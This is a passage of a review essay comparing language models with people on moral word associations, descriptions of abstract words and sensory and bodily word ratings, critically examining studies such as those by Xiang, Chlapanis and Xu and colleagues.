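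But the rankings don't show what people think is morally worst. In people's network, "vomit" scores lower than "thief", though hardly anyone believes that vomit is worse than theft. Small changes in the scores could also reorder people's list, since only four points separate first place from tenth.

The contrast is probably due in part to the shape of the networks. Xiang and colleagues found that the model's words for social wrongs form a dense group, in which each word is often a top reply to the others. Negative scores spread among the words in such a group, as they did with "vomit" in the chain, and the words end up with extreme scores. People's replies to "prejudice" are more scattered, and the most frequent is "pride", which presumably has a milder score. The title of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* may therefore be part of the reason "prejudice" missed people's top ten.

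The networks are much more alike at the positive end. "Church" comes first in both, and "religion" and "priest" are near the top. Xiang and colleagues also list words whose scores have opposite signs in the two networks. Most of these differences are tiny. "Immigrant" scores −0.62 for people and 1.1 for the model, on a scale where "disgusting" scores −28 or lower. The exception is "politician", which scores −6.6 for people and 6.5 for the model.

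### The replies themselves

The replies are easier to interpret than the scores. The table gives the four most frequent replies to each cue and the four most frequent that came from only one side.

| Cue | People's top replies | Model's top replies | Only people | Only the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prejudice" | pride, racism, black, race | bias, racism, discrimination, bigotry | pride, black, race, racist | stereotypes, biases, stereotyping, bigoted |
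| "Racism" | black, white, bad, prejudice | prejudice, discrimination, bigotry, inequality | black, white, bad, bigot | inequality, segregation, equality, pain |
| "Vomit" | puke, sick, gross, barf | nausea, sickness, stomach, stomachache | gross, spew, smell, green | stomachache, queasy, hangover, poisoning |
| "Gross" | disgusting, nasty, ugly, fat | disgusting, vomit, nauseating, revolting | fat, net, large, yuck | nauseating, disgusted, queasy, nausea |

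The responses to "vomit" best support the authors' view. People mentioned its smell and colour, but the model never replied "smell" or "green" in a hundred runs. People also replied "gross" to "vomit" and "yuck" to "gross", which are words people say while recoiling. The model replied "revolting" and "nauseating", which describe the same reaction in a more detached way.

Xiang and colleagues describe the model's replies to "vomit" as causal. That is right for "hangover" and "poisoning", but "nausea" and "queasy" describe how being sick feels. The model's replies are therefore arguably more interoceptive than people's. Two of people's four most frequent replies, "puke" and "barf", are just informal synonyms. Xiang and colleagues take these synonyms as a sign of direct experience, but someone without that experience could learn them from a thesaurus.

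For "prejudice", people's replies were more specific than the model's. People named race, which is one of the things prejudice is about, and a group that suffers from it, while the model mostly gave near-synonyms and general terms. This difference has little to do with the senses, since "race" and "racist" are no easier to see or smell than "bias" and "bigotry". A person could be more specific because of something they have lived through or something they have read.

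### Emotion and concreteness

Xiang and colleagues also measured how emotional and how concrete the replies were to the fifty most negative cues in each network for each foundation. In the table, people's figures come first and the model's second. Differences marked † are not statistically significant.

| Foundation | "Emotional" replies | Emotional intensity | "Concrete" replies | Average concreteness |
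|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 72% / 61% | 4.24 / 4.10† | 35% / 24% | 3.0 / 2.7 |
| Fairness | 67% / 54% | 3.71 / 3.77† | 24% / 12% | 2.6 / 2.2 |
| Loyalty | 69% / 54% | 3.80 / 3.82† | 24% / 12% | 2.5 / 2.3 |
| Authority | 67% / 59% | 3.78 / 4.10 | 29% / 16% | 2.7 / 2.5 |
| Sanctity | 69% / 58% | 3.81 / 3.60 | 40% / 33% | 3.2 / 3.0 |
| All negative cues | 66% / 55% | 3.30 / 3.17 | 42% / 36% | 3.1 / 2.9 |

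The first column is weaker evidence than it looks that the model's replies are less emotional, because it uses an unusual definition. A reply counted as emotional if it appeared in a lexicon of over 13,000 English words that people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel). The lexicon includes words however they were rated, even some at the relaxed or bored end of the arousal scale. It also lists words in their dictionary forms, so "stereotypes" and "biases" would have counted as unemotional, however people feel about them, unless the researchers first reduced plurals to singulars. The column may mostly show that people used more ordinary words than the model, rather than more emotional ones.

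Emotional intensity is a better measure, because it uses the lexicon's arousal ratings and gives more weight to frequent replies. People's replies were more intense for sanctity (by 0.21), and the model's were more intense for authority (by 0.32). There was no significant difference for the other three foundations. Across all negative cues, people's replies were slightly more intense. So the claim that people's moral associations are more emotional than the model's holds up reasonably well for sanctity, but not for moral words in general.

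The result for concreteness is more consistent. The model's replies were more abstract on every foundation and by both measures, although the averages differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 on a five-point scale. Some of the gap may come from scoring words out of context. For example, "black" probably scores as fairly concrete because it is a colour, but someone who replies "black" to "racism" is thinking of race.

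The model also doesn't seem to lack concrete replies in general. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared people's and models' first replies to 490 cues from the whole Small World of Words list. On average, people's replies were 1.14 times as concrete as the cue, and Llama's 1.18 times. For abstract cues, however, concreteness tended to rise more in people's replies than in the models'. Most names for social wrongs are abstract, so the difference that Xiang and colleagues found may have to do mainly with abstract words and not with morality in particular.

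### Does co-occurrence explain the difference?

Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's reliance on statistical patterns in text, while people also draw on physical and emotional experience. They warn that such a model might misjudge how serious a harm is, but they tested neither judgements of harm nor their explanation for the difference. They did not count how often the words appear together in any text. They also did not test a base model, so they cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of learning from text.

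Several of the replies that only people gave are words that often appear with the cue in text. If text statistics explained the model's replies, we would expect the model to favour such words. "Pride" is people's most frequent reply to "prejudice", plausibly because of Austen's title, which links the two words without describing what prejudice looks or feels like. The title must have appeared very often in Llama's training data, but "pride" is not among the model's replies. Similarly, only people replied "net" to "gross", as in gross and net pay. Only people replied "type" and "sort" to "kind", while only the model replied "nurturing" and "charitable". In these cases people followed common phrases and other meanings of the word, while the model kept to the moral or emotional sense.

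Instruction tuning could produce this pattern, since a model tuned towards polite answers might avoid replying "fat" to "gross", or "black" and "white" to "racism". Only people replied "pedophile" to "priest". The task's instructions could matter too, since they present it as a game that helps scientists understand how meaning is organised. A model trained to follow instructions might respond with words of related meaning, where a person would say what came to mind. These explanations fit the replies at least as well as the paper's own, but nobody has tested them on these data either.

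A test would need a model whose training text is public. Ai2 has released both its OLMo models and their training data (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026, *Machine individuality*). Researchers could count how often "vomit" appears near "smell" and near "nausea" in that text, then collect word associations from the base and instruction-tuned versions. If the base model gave "pride" for "prejudice" and the tuned one didn't, tuning would be the likely cause of the difference. If "smell" were common near "vomit" in the text but neither version gave it as an association, co-occurrence would be a poor explanation.

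*Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind* (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence that word statistics lack some of what people's associations contain. The researchers asked people which two of three words, such as "rose", "tulip" and "daffodil", were most closely related, and asked others to rate the similarity of pairs. They predicted the answers using two kinds of model, one built from text and one from human word associations, then added visual features, or information about valence and arousal, to each. The additions improved the text-based models more, which suggests that the associations already contained some of this information.

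*Predicting Lexical Norms* reports the related result that human associations predicted ratings of valence, arousal and dominance clearly better than text co-occurrence did. But it also notes that the associations and the ratings both come from people. The two tasks may share processes such as searching memory, which would give associations an advantage unrelated to the senses. The same doubt applies to the similarity judgements that De Deyne and colleagues used. Both studies also tested older text-based models. Llama's replies matched people's better than word2vec's neighbours did, so the gap between human associations and text may be smaller for large language models.

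### Would another model reply differently?

Xiang and colleagues tested only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, whereas one study of how models describe abstract words covers 21. Other association data suggest that the choice of model mattered. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) uses the LLM World of Words, a collection made by repeating the human experiment with Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built networks from this collection for several word lists, including one based on Moral Foundations Theory. Fewer than half of the words in the networks were common to people and models, and Llama-3.1-8B shared the fewest links with people.

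Zhang and Ma also used the associations to predict human ratings of valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness. People's own associations predicted all four best, and Llama's predicted them worst. Mistral-7B did better than Llama, although the two models are about the same size and neither has a body. Something other than embodiment must explain the difference between them, perhaps their training text or their tuning, and it could also explain part of the difference between Llama and people.

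Another complication is that Xiang and colleagues chose a temperature of 2.1, which made the replies more varied but less typical. Rodriguez and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B at several temperatures and measured how typical its first replies were, meaning how much more popular they were with people than the average reply to the same cue. Llama scored 1.81 at a temperature of 1 but only 1.00 at 2, while people's own replies scored 1.67. The high temperature probably had little effect on which replies to "vomit" were most frequent, since raising the temperature narrows the gaps between likely and unlikely words without reversing their order. It could have affected the percentages of emotional and concrete replies more, because rare or odd words are less likely to be in a lexicon. The average concreteness of Llama's replies hardly changed with temperature, which makes the finding about concreteness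 safer.

Models also differ in how they rate words. Kriegmair and Wulff had ten instruction-tuned models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including morality. On average, about 17% of the variation came from individual models' reactions to particular words, beyond any general tendency to rate high or low. The figure was about 5% for valence and 23% for arousal. The models largely agree on which words are pleasant but agree much less on which are exciting, so generalising about emotional intensity from one model would be risky.

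A larger model does not necessarily reproduce the variety in people's replies better. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-32B, which is four times the size of Llama-3.1-8B. When the cue was "beach", 47% of people replied "sand" first, and people gave 30 different first replies in total. Qwen replied "sand" all hundred times. Across all the cues, people gave an average of 38.4 different first replies, while Qwen gave 1.4 at a temperature of 1. Its replies were very typical of people, but a hundred runs resembled one conventional person answering a hundred times. For "prejudice", the rare replies may be the ones that depend most on experience. Someone who lost a flat because of their accent might reply "landlord", and a model that gives only the most common answers would miss that reply.

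## Do models describe abstract words as people do?

Word associations are mostly single words, but a person with time to describe "prejudice" might mention a job interview that ended early, or how it felt to be laughed at. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 language models description tasks of this kind. The models' descriptions of abstract words matched people's poorly, with too many verbal associations and too few feelings and other inner states. The same models came much closer to people when asked for ratings, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or morality. The difference in descriptions is probably real, but smaller than the paper's main figures suggest.

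### What people list

The human descriptions come from two earlier studies. Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, asked 60 people at Ulm University in Germany to write down about four properties, situations or associations for each of 50 abstract nouns. Ten people saw each noun, and the final list had 296 nouns. Two trained coders sorted the replies into categories, which the researchers illustrated with "sympathy":

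| Category | What it covers | Replies to "sympathy" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Anything the senses can detect, including movements and bodily feelings such as stomach ache | hug |
| Internal state and emotion | Feelings, motives and thoughts, and traits of character that imply an evaluation | joy |
| Social | People being together or dealing with each other | friends |
| Verbal association | Things linked to the word by theme or symbol, and other abstract ideas | sun, karma |

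On average, 33.7% of the replies were sensorimotor, 32.5% were inner states, 26.0% were verbal associations and 7.8% were social. Most of the sensorimotor replies were sights or movements. Smells made up only 0.3% of all replies, and interoceptive feelings 1.3%, so a model could leave out smells and nausea entirely and still score almost as well on this test. The study therefore provides evidence about words like "prejudice" but very little about words like "vomit".

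Individual words vary widely around these averages. "Criticism" and "argument" fall in a group that people described mostly through inner states. "Dignity" falls in a smaller group for which about half the replies were verbal associations, so people also describe at least one important moral concept largely through other words.

Kelly, Kenett and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual structure of emotions*, collected descriptions from native English speakers. Chlapanis and colleagues used 236 of their abstract words, half of which name emotions. This version of the task is a guessing game in which the player gives clues that would let a partner identify the word. The instructions forbid giving synonyms or listing whatever comes to mind. The four categories also differ, and the one closest to inner states is called "introspective".

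### Matching people word by word

Chlapanis and colleagues asked each model for four properties of each German noun, translated into English, and for five clues to each of the English words. They did this ten times per word. Another language model sorted the replies by type, and the share of each type made up the word's profile. In an invented example of the pattern they found, people's replies to "prejudice" might be 30% sensorimotor, 35% inner states, 10% social and 25% verbal, while a model's might be 20%, 15%, 10% and 55%.

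Averaging such profiles over all the words shows whether a model lists too few inner states overall. The main score instead measures whether the model lists them for the *same words* as people do. It uses the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall together in exact proportion. The table below gives invented percentages of inner states for three words.

| Word | People | Model A | Model B |
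|---|---|---|---|
| "Prejudice" | 35 | 15 | 55 |
| "Betrayal" | 55 | 35 | 25 |
| "Theory" | 25 | 5 | 35 |
| Average | 38 | 18 | 38 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Model A lists far fewer inner states than people do but gets a perfect correlation, because its figure is always exactly 20 points lower than theirs. Model B matches people's average but gets a negative correlation, because it lists inner states for the wrong words. The researchers calculated a correlation like this for each of the four categories and averaged the results.

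### What the models listed

Llama 3.1 70B did best on the 293 German nouns that the researchers kept, with an average correlation of 0.37. They estimated that two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97. For the English words, the main text gives a best score of 0.33, though the full results list one model at 0.36. The figure for two groups of people is about 0.91.

All the models made broadly the same errors on the German nouns. They gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did, but about the same shares of sensorimotor and social replies. Claude Opus 4.6 listed sensorimotor properties about as often as people, yet its correlation with people in that category was only 0.20, so like Model B it often listed them for different words than people did.

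The results for English words confirm the poor match between models and people, but they can't confirm the surplus of verbal associations because Kelly's scheme has no category for them. The poor match isn't limited to what comes to mind first, since the instructions rule out such answers.

The models' profiles resembled each other much more than they resembled people's, even when the models came from different companies. Larger models did no better overall. Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters, 0.29 with 12 billion and 0.20 with 27 billion. Llama improved with size, from 0.28 to 0.37, but OpenAI's open-weight model got worse, from 0.30 to 0.20.

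The models did better on Kelly's concrete words than on abstract ones, so Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But the models' scores on the concrete words ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, against at least 0.92 for people, so by this measure they also describe concrete things quite unlike people. Some of the mismatch must come from something other than abstractness, such as how models approach the task or how coders sort their replies.

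### Asking directly

For the rating task, Chlapanis and colleagues used norms from *Defining a Conceptual Topography of Word Concreteness* (Troche, Crutch and Reilly, 2017). In that study, 328 people in the United States rated about 750 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, sound, emotion, social interaction and morality. They used a seven-point scale to show how much they agreed with a statement for each dimension. The statement for emotion was "I relate this word with human emotion", and the one for morality referred to "morality, rules or any other thing that governs my behavior".

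The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people. The paper gives two different ceilings for this correlation, about 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in two appendices. If the lower ceiling is right, Sonnet agreed with people almost as well as another group of people would. The reliability figures that Troche and colleagues published average 0.86, which is closer to the higher ceiling.

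The last column of the table shows the average score across morality, emotion, thought and polarity (how strongly a word stirs good or bad feelings). The paper gives no separate scores for morality or emotion.

| Model | Describing, all categories | Describing, inner states | Rating, all dimensions | Rating, emotion, polarity, morality and thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.242 | 0.760 | 0.787 |
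| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.205 | 0.755 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.258 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.464 | 0.707 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.283 | 0.356 | 0.341 | 0.736 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 | 0.115 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.297 | 0.588 |

Ratings improved with model size overall, but most of the improvement was in sensory dimensions such as colour and taste. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues, also found weaknesses in this area. In the last column, 20 of the 21 models scored between 0.68 and 0.79, and Llama's score barely changed between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Xiang and colleagues found the 8-billion-parameter version's associations more abstract than people's. That version can evidently identify fairly well which words people connect with feelings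 and morals, even if its associations don't always reflect this.

Even a good score on morality would be a modest achievement. The statement covers rules of every kind, so "deadline" might get a high rating because deadlines govern behaviour. The ratings also measure how strongly a word relates to morality, not whether the thing is good or bad, so "kindness" and "cruelty" could both get a 7. They can show that a model connects cruelty with morality, but not that it classes cruelty as wrong.

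### Knowing something and volunteering it

Chlapanis and colleagues interpret the contrast as a difference between having information and using it. In their view, the models can recover the link between a word and a feeling when asked about it directly, but don't use it as people do when describing the word freely. Similarly, a witness might leave the smell of smoke out of a statement but confirm it when a police officer asks.

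The study tested single words, so it provides no direct evidence about summaries. If the same holds for longer texts, though, it could matter a good deal in practice. A model summarising a tenant's complaint might leave out the tenant's humiliation, even if it would have recognised it when asked, and someone relying on the summary would not learn of it.

The contrast between 0.37 and 0.76 is also harder to interpret because the two tasks used different words. The German list contains only abstract nouns, whereas Troche and colleagues chose words ranging from abstract ("assumption") to concrete ("tomato"). On a mixed list, a model can get a decent correlation for morality or taste by telling abstract words from concrete ones. Correlations tend to be lower when all the words are of one kind, as on the German list. Asking the models to rate the 293 German nouns would have made a fairer comparison,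 but it would also have required new ratings from people.

Descriptions are also harder to interpret than ratings. Troche and colleagues chose ratings partly because they thought feature lists worked better for concrete words. It is easier to list the features of a drill than of magnitude. According to *The semantic richness of abstract concepts*, such lists reflect regularities in how people describe a concept but don't directly show how they represent it, since some aspects are hard to put into words. The same caution should apply to models' lists.

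Earlier work also found that a model's apparent knowledge depends on the task. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, studied 30 concrete words, half naming tools and half naming reptiles or amphibians. They measured how similar the things were in three ways: from lists of their features, from choices about which of two words was closer to a third, and from direct ratings. People's results were similar across the three methods, with each method accounting for 72% to 96% of the variation in another. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was less consistent. Its similarity ratings accounted for less than half the variation in the results from its lists and choices.

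GPT-3 also linked far more features to words when asked about each pair than when asked to list features. Its lists contained 786 links between a word and a feature. When Suresh and colleagues asked about every possible pair, for example whether alligators are ectothermic (cold-blooded), it answered yes to 7,845. Similarities based on these answers matched people's better than those based on the original lists. GPT-3 answered yes to 45% of all pairs, so some of those answers may have been indiscriminate, but the original lists clearly left out a lot.

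Suresh and colleagues suggested that people use a stable core of conceptual knowledge in every task, and that language models may lack one. That could also explain the results for abstract words. A simpler possible explanation is that models have learned different habits for different kinds of question. GPT-3 is long out of date, and it did worst at rating, the task on which the 2026 models did best.

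### Features inside Gemma 3

If models can rate words for emotion, their internal activity should carry information about emotion. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for this information in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity, like the directions that linear probes find. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, as they choose the categories for a probe, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

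To find candidate features, the researchers collected 426 nouns that other norms placed clearly in one of four groups: sensorimotor, internal, social or abstract. A language model wrote ten riddle-like sentences ending in each noun. The researchers removed the noun, ran the rest of the sentence through Gemma, and recorded which features were active just before the missing noun. They kept any feature that responded to at least five nouns from the same group. Then they gave Gemma the nouns from the rating study, asked it to generate properties, and compared each feature's activity with people's ratings.

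For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, sometimes more strongly than Gemma's own ratings did. So the information is present when the model starts to describe a word, even if the description doesn't reflect it.

What the features represent is less certain. Among the features available on a public website, another language model labelled the one that best represented inner states "emotional and motivational states", which fits well. But it labelled the one that best represented time "value-laden outcomes", which has little to do with time. Some features may also respond to abstract words in general. Abstract words tend to score higher in the human ratings of emotion, morality and thought, so such a feature would correlate with all three. The paper doesn't report a feature for morality.

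The researchers also steered the smaller Gemma model by fixing one feature at a high level, then repeated the task with the German nouns. A feature for inner states raised the share of inner-state replies by 9.4 percentage points, and a social feature raised the share of social replies by 14.7 points. Sensory and motor features each raised the share of sensorimotor replies by about 5 points. These increases aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had to use a weaker setting for the inner-state feature to keep the model following instructions.

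These results show that the features affect what Gemma writes, but not that steering makes its descriptions more human. The researchers say steering doesn't close the gap. Fixing a feature at a high level pushes Gemma towards describing "theory", as well as "betrayal", in terms of inner states. As with Model A, adding the same amount to every word changes the average but not the correlation.

### How large is the gap?

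The ceilings of 0.97 and 0.91 estimate how closely the average profile from one group of people would match the average profile from another group of the same size. A single person's profile would match much less closely, so a model could fall well short of the ceilings and still resemble people about as well as they resemble each other.

We can estimate how well an individual would do with the Spearman–Brown formula, which the researchers used for their ceilings:

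R = Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

R is the correlation between the averages of two groups of N people, and ρ is the correlation between two individuals. About 30 people described each English word, so with N = 30 and R = 0.91, ρ is about 0.25. One person's correlation with the group average is the square root of ρR, or about 0.48. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people differ from one another only at random, but it suggests that the best model's 0.36 should be compared with about 0.48 as well as 0.91. The models still fall short, even though each had the advantage of averaging over ten attempts.

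The same calculation casts doubt on the higher ceiling. Only ten people described each German noun, so a ceiling of 0.97 would mean that two individuals agree at nearly 0.8. That is hard to believe when each person gave three or four replies per noun and two individuals agree at 0.25 on the English words. The true ceiling is probably lower, but even a much lower one could be far above 0.37.

Using a language model to sort the replies seems to have had little effect on the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed with a human annotator on 67% of 2,077 replies to the German nouns, compared with 77% agreement between the two coders in Ulm. But for three leading models, using Gemini's sorting instead of a person's changed the average correlation with people by only about 0.014, and the share of replies in each category by about two percentage points.

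That check doesn't cover differences between the coders in Ulm, who sorted people's replies, and those who sorted the models' replies. Chlapanis and colleagues could not re-sort people's replies because Harpaintner and colleagues did not publish the individual replies in a usable form. If the two sets of coders applied different standards, every model would match people less well. The models would also look more alike, because the same coder sorted all of their replies.

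At least one sign suggests that the human coders and Gemini drew the categories differently. The German study counted descriptions of a person's character that imply an evaluation as inner states. Gemini's instructions left these out and mentioned only internal processes such as motivation and emotion. If a model described "prejudice" as "narrow-minded", the coders in Ulm might have counted an inner state, while Gemini might have counted a verbal association. This could explain some of the shortage of inner states, and it is most likely to affect moral words because so many of them evaluate people. The paper doesn't report results for moral words separately, so we can't tell how much difference it made.

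The instructions also differed. The example given to the students in Ulm was "hallucination", with "colorful", "loud" and "hearing voices" as possible replies. The models' example was "sympathy", with one reply from each category. The first example may have led the students towards sensory replies, but the second should have led the models to include inner states, which makes the shortage of them in the models' replies more striking.

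Translation probably matters less, because the scores were about as low for Kelly's words, which were in English from the start. Still, a German noun and its English translation don't have quite the same associations, and the researchers had to drop two nouns because their translations duplicated others.

Instruction tuning is a more serious rival explanation, as it was for the word associations. The paper lists no base models among the 21 and identifies several as instruction-tuned. Tuning might make models more likely to give neat definitions than to describe feelings and scenes. If developers tune their models in similar ways, that could also explain why the models resemble each other.

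Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the models' surplus of verbal associations to training on text prediction, and infer that larger models and better text are unlikely to close the gap. Size made no consistent difference among the models they tested, but those models also differed in their training data and tuning, and the sizes of the commercial ones are estimates. None of the experiments varied the training method, or trained a model on human descriptions to see whether its own became more like them. Since the models already contain much of the relevant information, a fairly small change in training might be enough to make them include it in their descriptions.

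## Which sensory and bodily features can be learned from text?

When asked directly, a language model can usually tell which words people connect with morality or emotion. Models have more difficulty learning from text how strongly people smell a thing, taste it or feel it inside the body. Xu and colleagues found that models' ratings matched people's best on scales such as valence and concreteness, less well on the senses, and worst on bodily movement. But GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested, did not fit this pattern well, and later studies suggest that the results depend a good deal on the model and on how researchers measure agreement.

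### Eighteen scales

Xu and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 words and 18 scales. Seven scales came from the Glasgow norms, for which 829 people from the University of Glasgow community rated words for valence, arousal, dominance, concreteness, imageability, size, and association with male or female behaviour. The other eleven came from the Lancaster norms and cover six senses and five parts of the body. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (2019), Lynott, Connell and colleagues had 3,500 people rate 39,707 words online on scales from 0 to 5. The instructions described interoception, one of the six senses, as "sensations inside the body". According to *Sensorimotor distance*, a study that reuses these ratings, their reliability was between 0.85 and 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

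The four models date from 2023. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience" in the Lancaster questions because the models had responded that they had no body. The models' ratings are therefore predictions of what people report.

People disagree about these ratings too, so the researchers used agreement between people as a benchmark. They correlated one person's ratings with another's, then a model's with a person's. A model failed on a scale if it agreed with people reliably less than people agreed with each other, and otherwise it passed. The four models passed 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven non-sensorimotor scales, but only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six passes on the senses and movement.

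The table gives the gap on some of the scales as Cohen's d, which is the average person–person correlation minus the average model–person correlation, divided by the typical spread around those averages. At 0, a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Higher figures mean worse agreement, and negative figures mean better.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
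| Valence | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Vision | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Interoception | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Torso movement | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |

GPT-3.5's figure for taste was 2.79, which means that nearly every pair of people would agree better than GPT-3.5 typically agrees with a person. On taste and interoception, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as well as another person did. Its figure was below 0.4 on every sensory and motor scale except hearing. The low pass rates for the senses and movement are therefore mostly due to the other three models.

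Matching a person's ratings as well as another person does is a fairly low bar, though. The average of many people's ratings does better, because personal quirks cancel out. A model that had learned the average ratings should therefore get a clearly negative figure, as GPT-4 did for valence, vision and touch but not for taste or interoception. The benchmark for the senses is also rather unreliable, since it is based on only 105 pairs of people.

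### Distances between words

Xu and colleagues also compared the distances between words, a method called representational similarity analysis, because comparing one scale at a time doesn't show how the scales combine. Vomit and sewage both smell strongly, for example, but only vomit is something people feel coming.

Suppose a person rates "vomit" 4 for smell and 5 for interoception, "sewage" 5 and 2, and "prejudice" 0 and 3. We can plot each word as a point, with smell on one axis and interoception on the other, and measure the straight-line distance between each pair. A model that underrates smells might rate "vomit" 1 and 5, "sewage" 3 and 0, and "prejudice" 0 and 3. These are the distances:

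| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Vomit" and "sewage" | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| "Vomit" and "prejudice" | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| "Sewage" and "prejudice" | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The pair that is closest in the person's ratings is the most distant in the model's. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.5. The researchers then made the scales comparable and repeated this comparison with all the words a person had rated, using all six senses, all five body parts or all seven Glasgow scales at once.

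On average, the correlations for the senses were only about 0.02 lower than those for the Glasgow scales in OpenAI's two models, while those for movement were about 0.21 lower. In Google's models, the correlations for the senses and for movement were both more than 0.2 lower. By this measure, OpenAI's models had hardly any more difficulty with the senses than with the Glasgow scales.

The results for movement may partly reflect disagreement between people. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) collected Lancaster-style ratings for 112 ambiguous words in sentences. A student's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.64 for the senses but about 0.47 for actions. Any such disagreement would lower a model's score in the distance analysis, which had no benchmark for how well people agree with each other. The models were also given a written description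 of the body parts, while people saw a picture.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Models do better on less specific questions about the body. Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* describes a study by Hiromichi Hagihara and Kazuki Miyazawa of 695 words that children learn early. Models' ratings agreed quite strongly with people's on how easily a body can interact with a thing, but poorly on iconicity, which is how closely a word's form resembles its meaning.

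### Did images make the difference?

If images explain GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, that lead should be largest on the scales most closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues correlated people's ratings on each scale with their ratings for vision, and found a correlation of 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste. They then used a regression to predict how much GPT-4 had improved over GPT-3.5 on each scale.

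GPT-4 had improved more on the more visual scales, and how visual a scale was accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement (R² = 0.70). The slope was 0.99, measured after a transformation that stretches out high correlations. If a scale unrelated to vision stayed the same, the transformed correlation for a scale as visual as imageability would rise by about 0.68, enough to take a correlation with people from 0.50 to 0.84. The relationship was weaker between PaLM and Gemini, with a slope of 0.43 and an R² of 0.26.

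A relation this close across 18 scales is suggestive, but for OpenAI it comes from a single pair of models. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in size and in other aspects of its training. Any change that mainly improved its grasp of visible things would produce the same pattern, as more text about physical objects might.

The regression also ranks interoception as one of the more visual scales, ahead of smell and hearing. This is probably because the researchers ignored the sign of each correlation, so a strong negative correlation counted as a strong link. People can't see nausea or guilt, so words that score high for interoception may tend to score low for vision.

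GPT-4 came much closer to individual people on taste than GPT-3.5 did, but learning from images probably doesn't explain the improvement. Taste has almost no link with vision, and Gemini, which also learned from images, remained very far from people on taste, smell and interoception. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

Later studies compare models that are more closely matched. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared two of Meta's text-only Llama models with versions that had an extra component for images. All the questions were in text. The image-trained versions answered more of them correctly (77.5% against 68.0% for the smaller pair, and 85.5% against 78.8% for the larger), and their advantage was greatest on the most concrete questions. The larger one's concreteness ratings were also closer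 to people's. But the smaller pair's gain of 9.5 points is surprisingly large for questions without images. The image-trained versions also had more parameters and may have differed from the text-only models in other ways.

Other comparisons of matched pairs found less benefit from image training. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) found that image training helped models use their knowledge of categories, such as which things are kinds of animal, to answer text questions, but did not substantially change that knowledge. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) tested models on a shape-counting task that is much easier from a picture than from a description. Given only the description, image-trained models did about as badly as text-only models. The paper concludes that this kind of training teaches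 a model to attend to pictures when they are present, but not to think visually about text.

*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, asks what the other senses would add to language and vision. It suggests that some senses, perhaps taste and smell, may contribute little to what people know about word meanings, and proposes testing this with models built from sound or smell data. It also asks how much sensory experience language already encodes, and language clearly encodes some. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites evidence that the vectors for colour words in text-only models are arranged in a way that matches how people perceive the colours. Blind people also learn a good deal about colour from talk.

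If language carries that much, a model that improves after image training may already have had the information from text and only become better at using it, as Qin and colleagues found for categories.

### Newer models and older vectors

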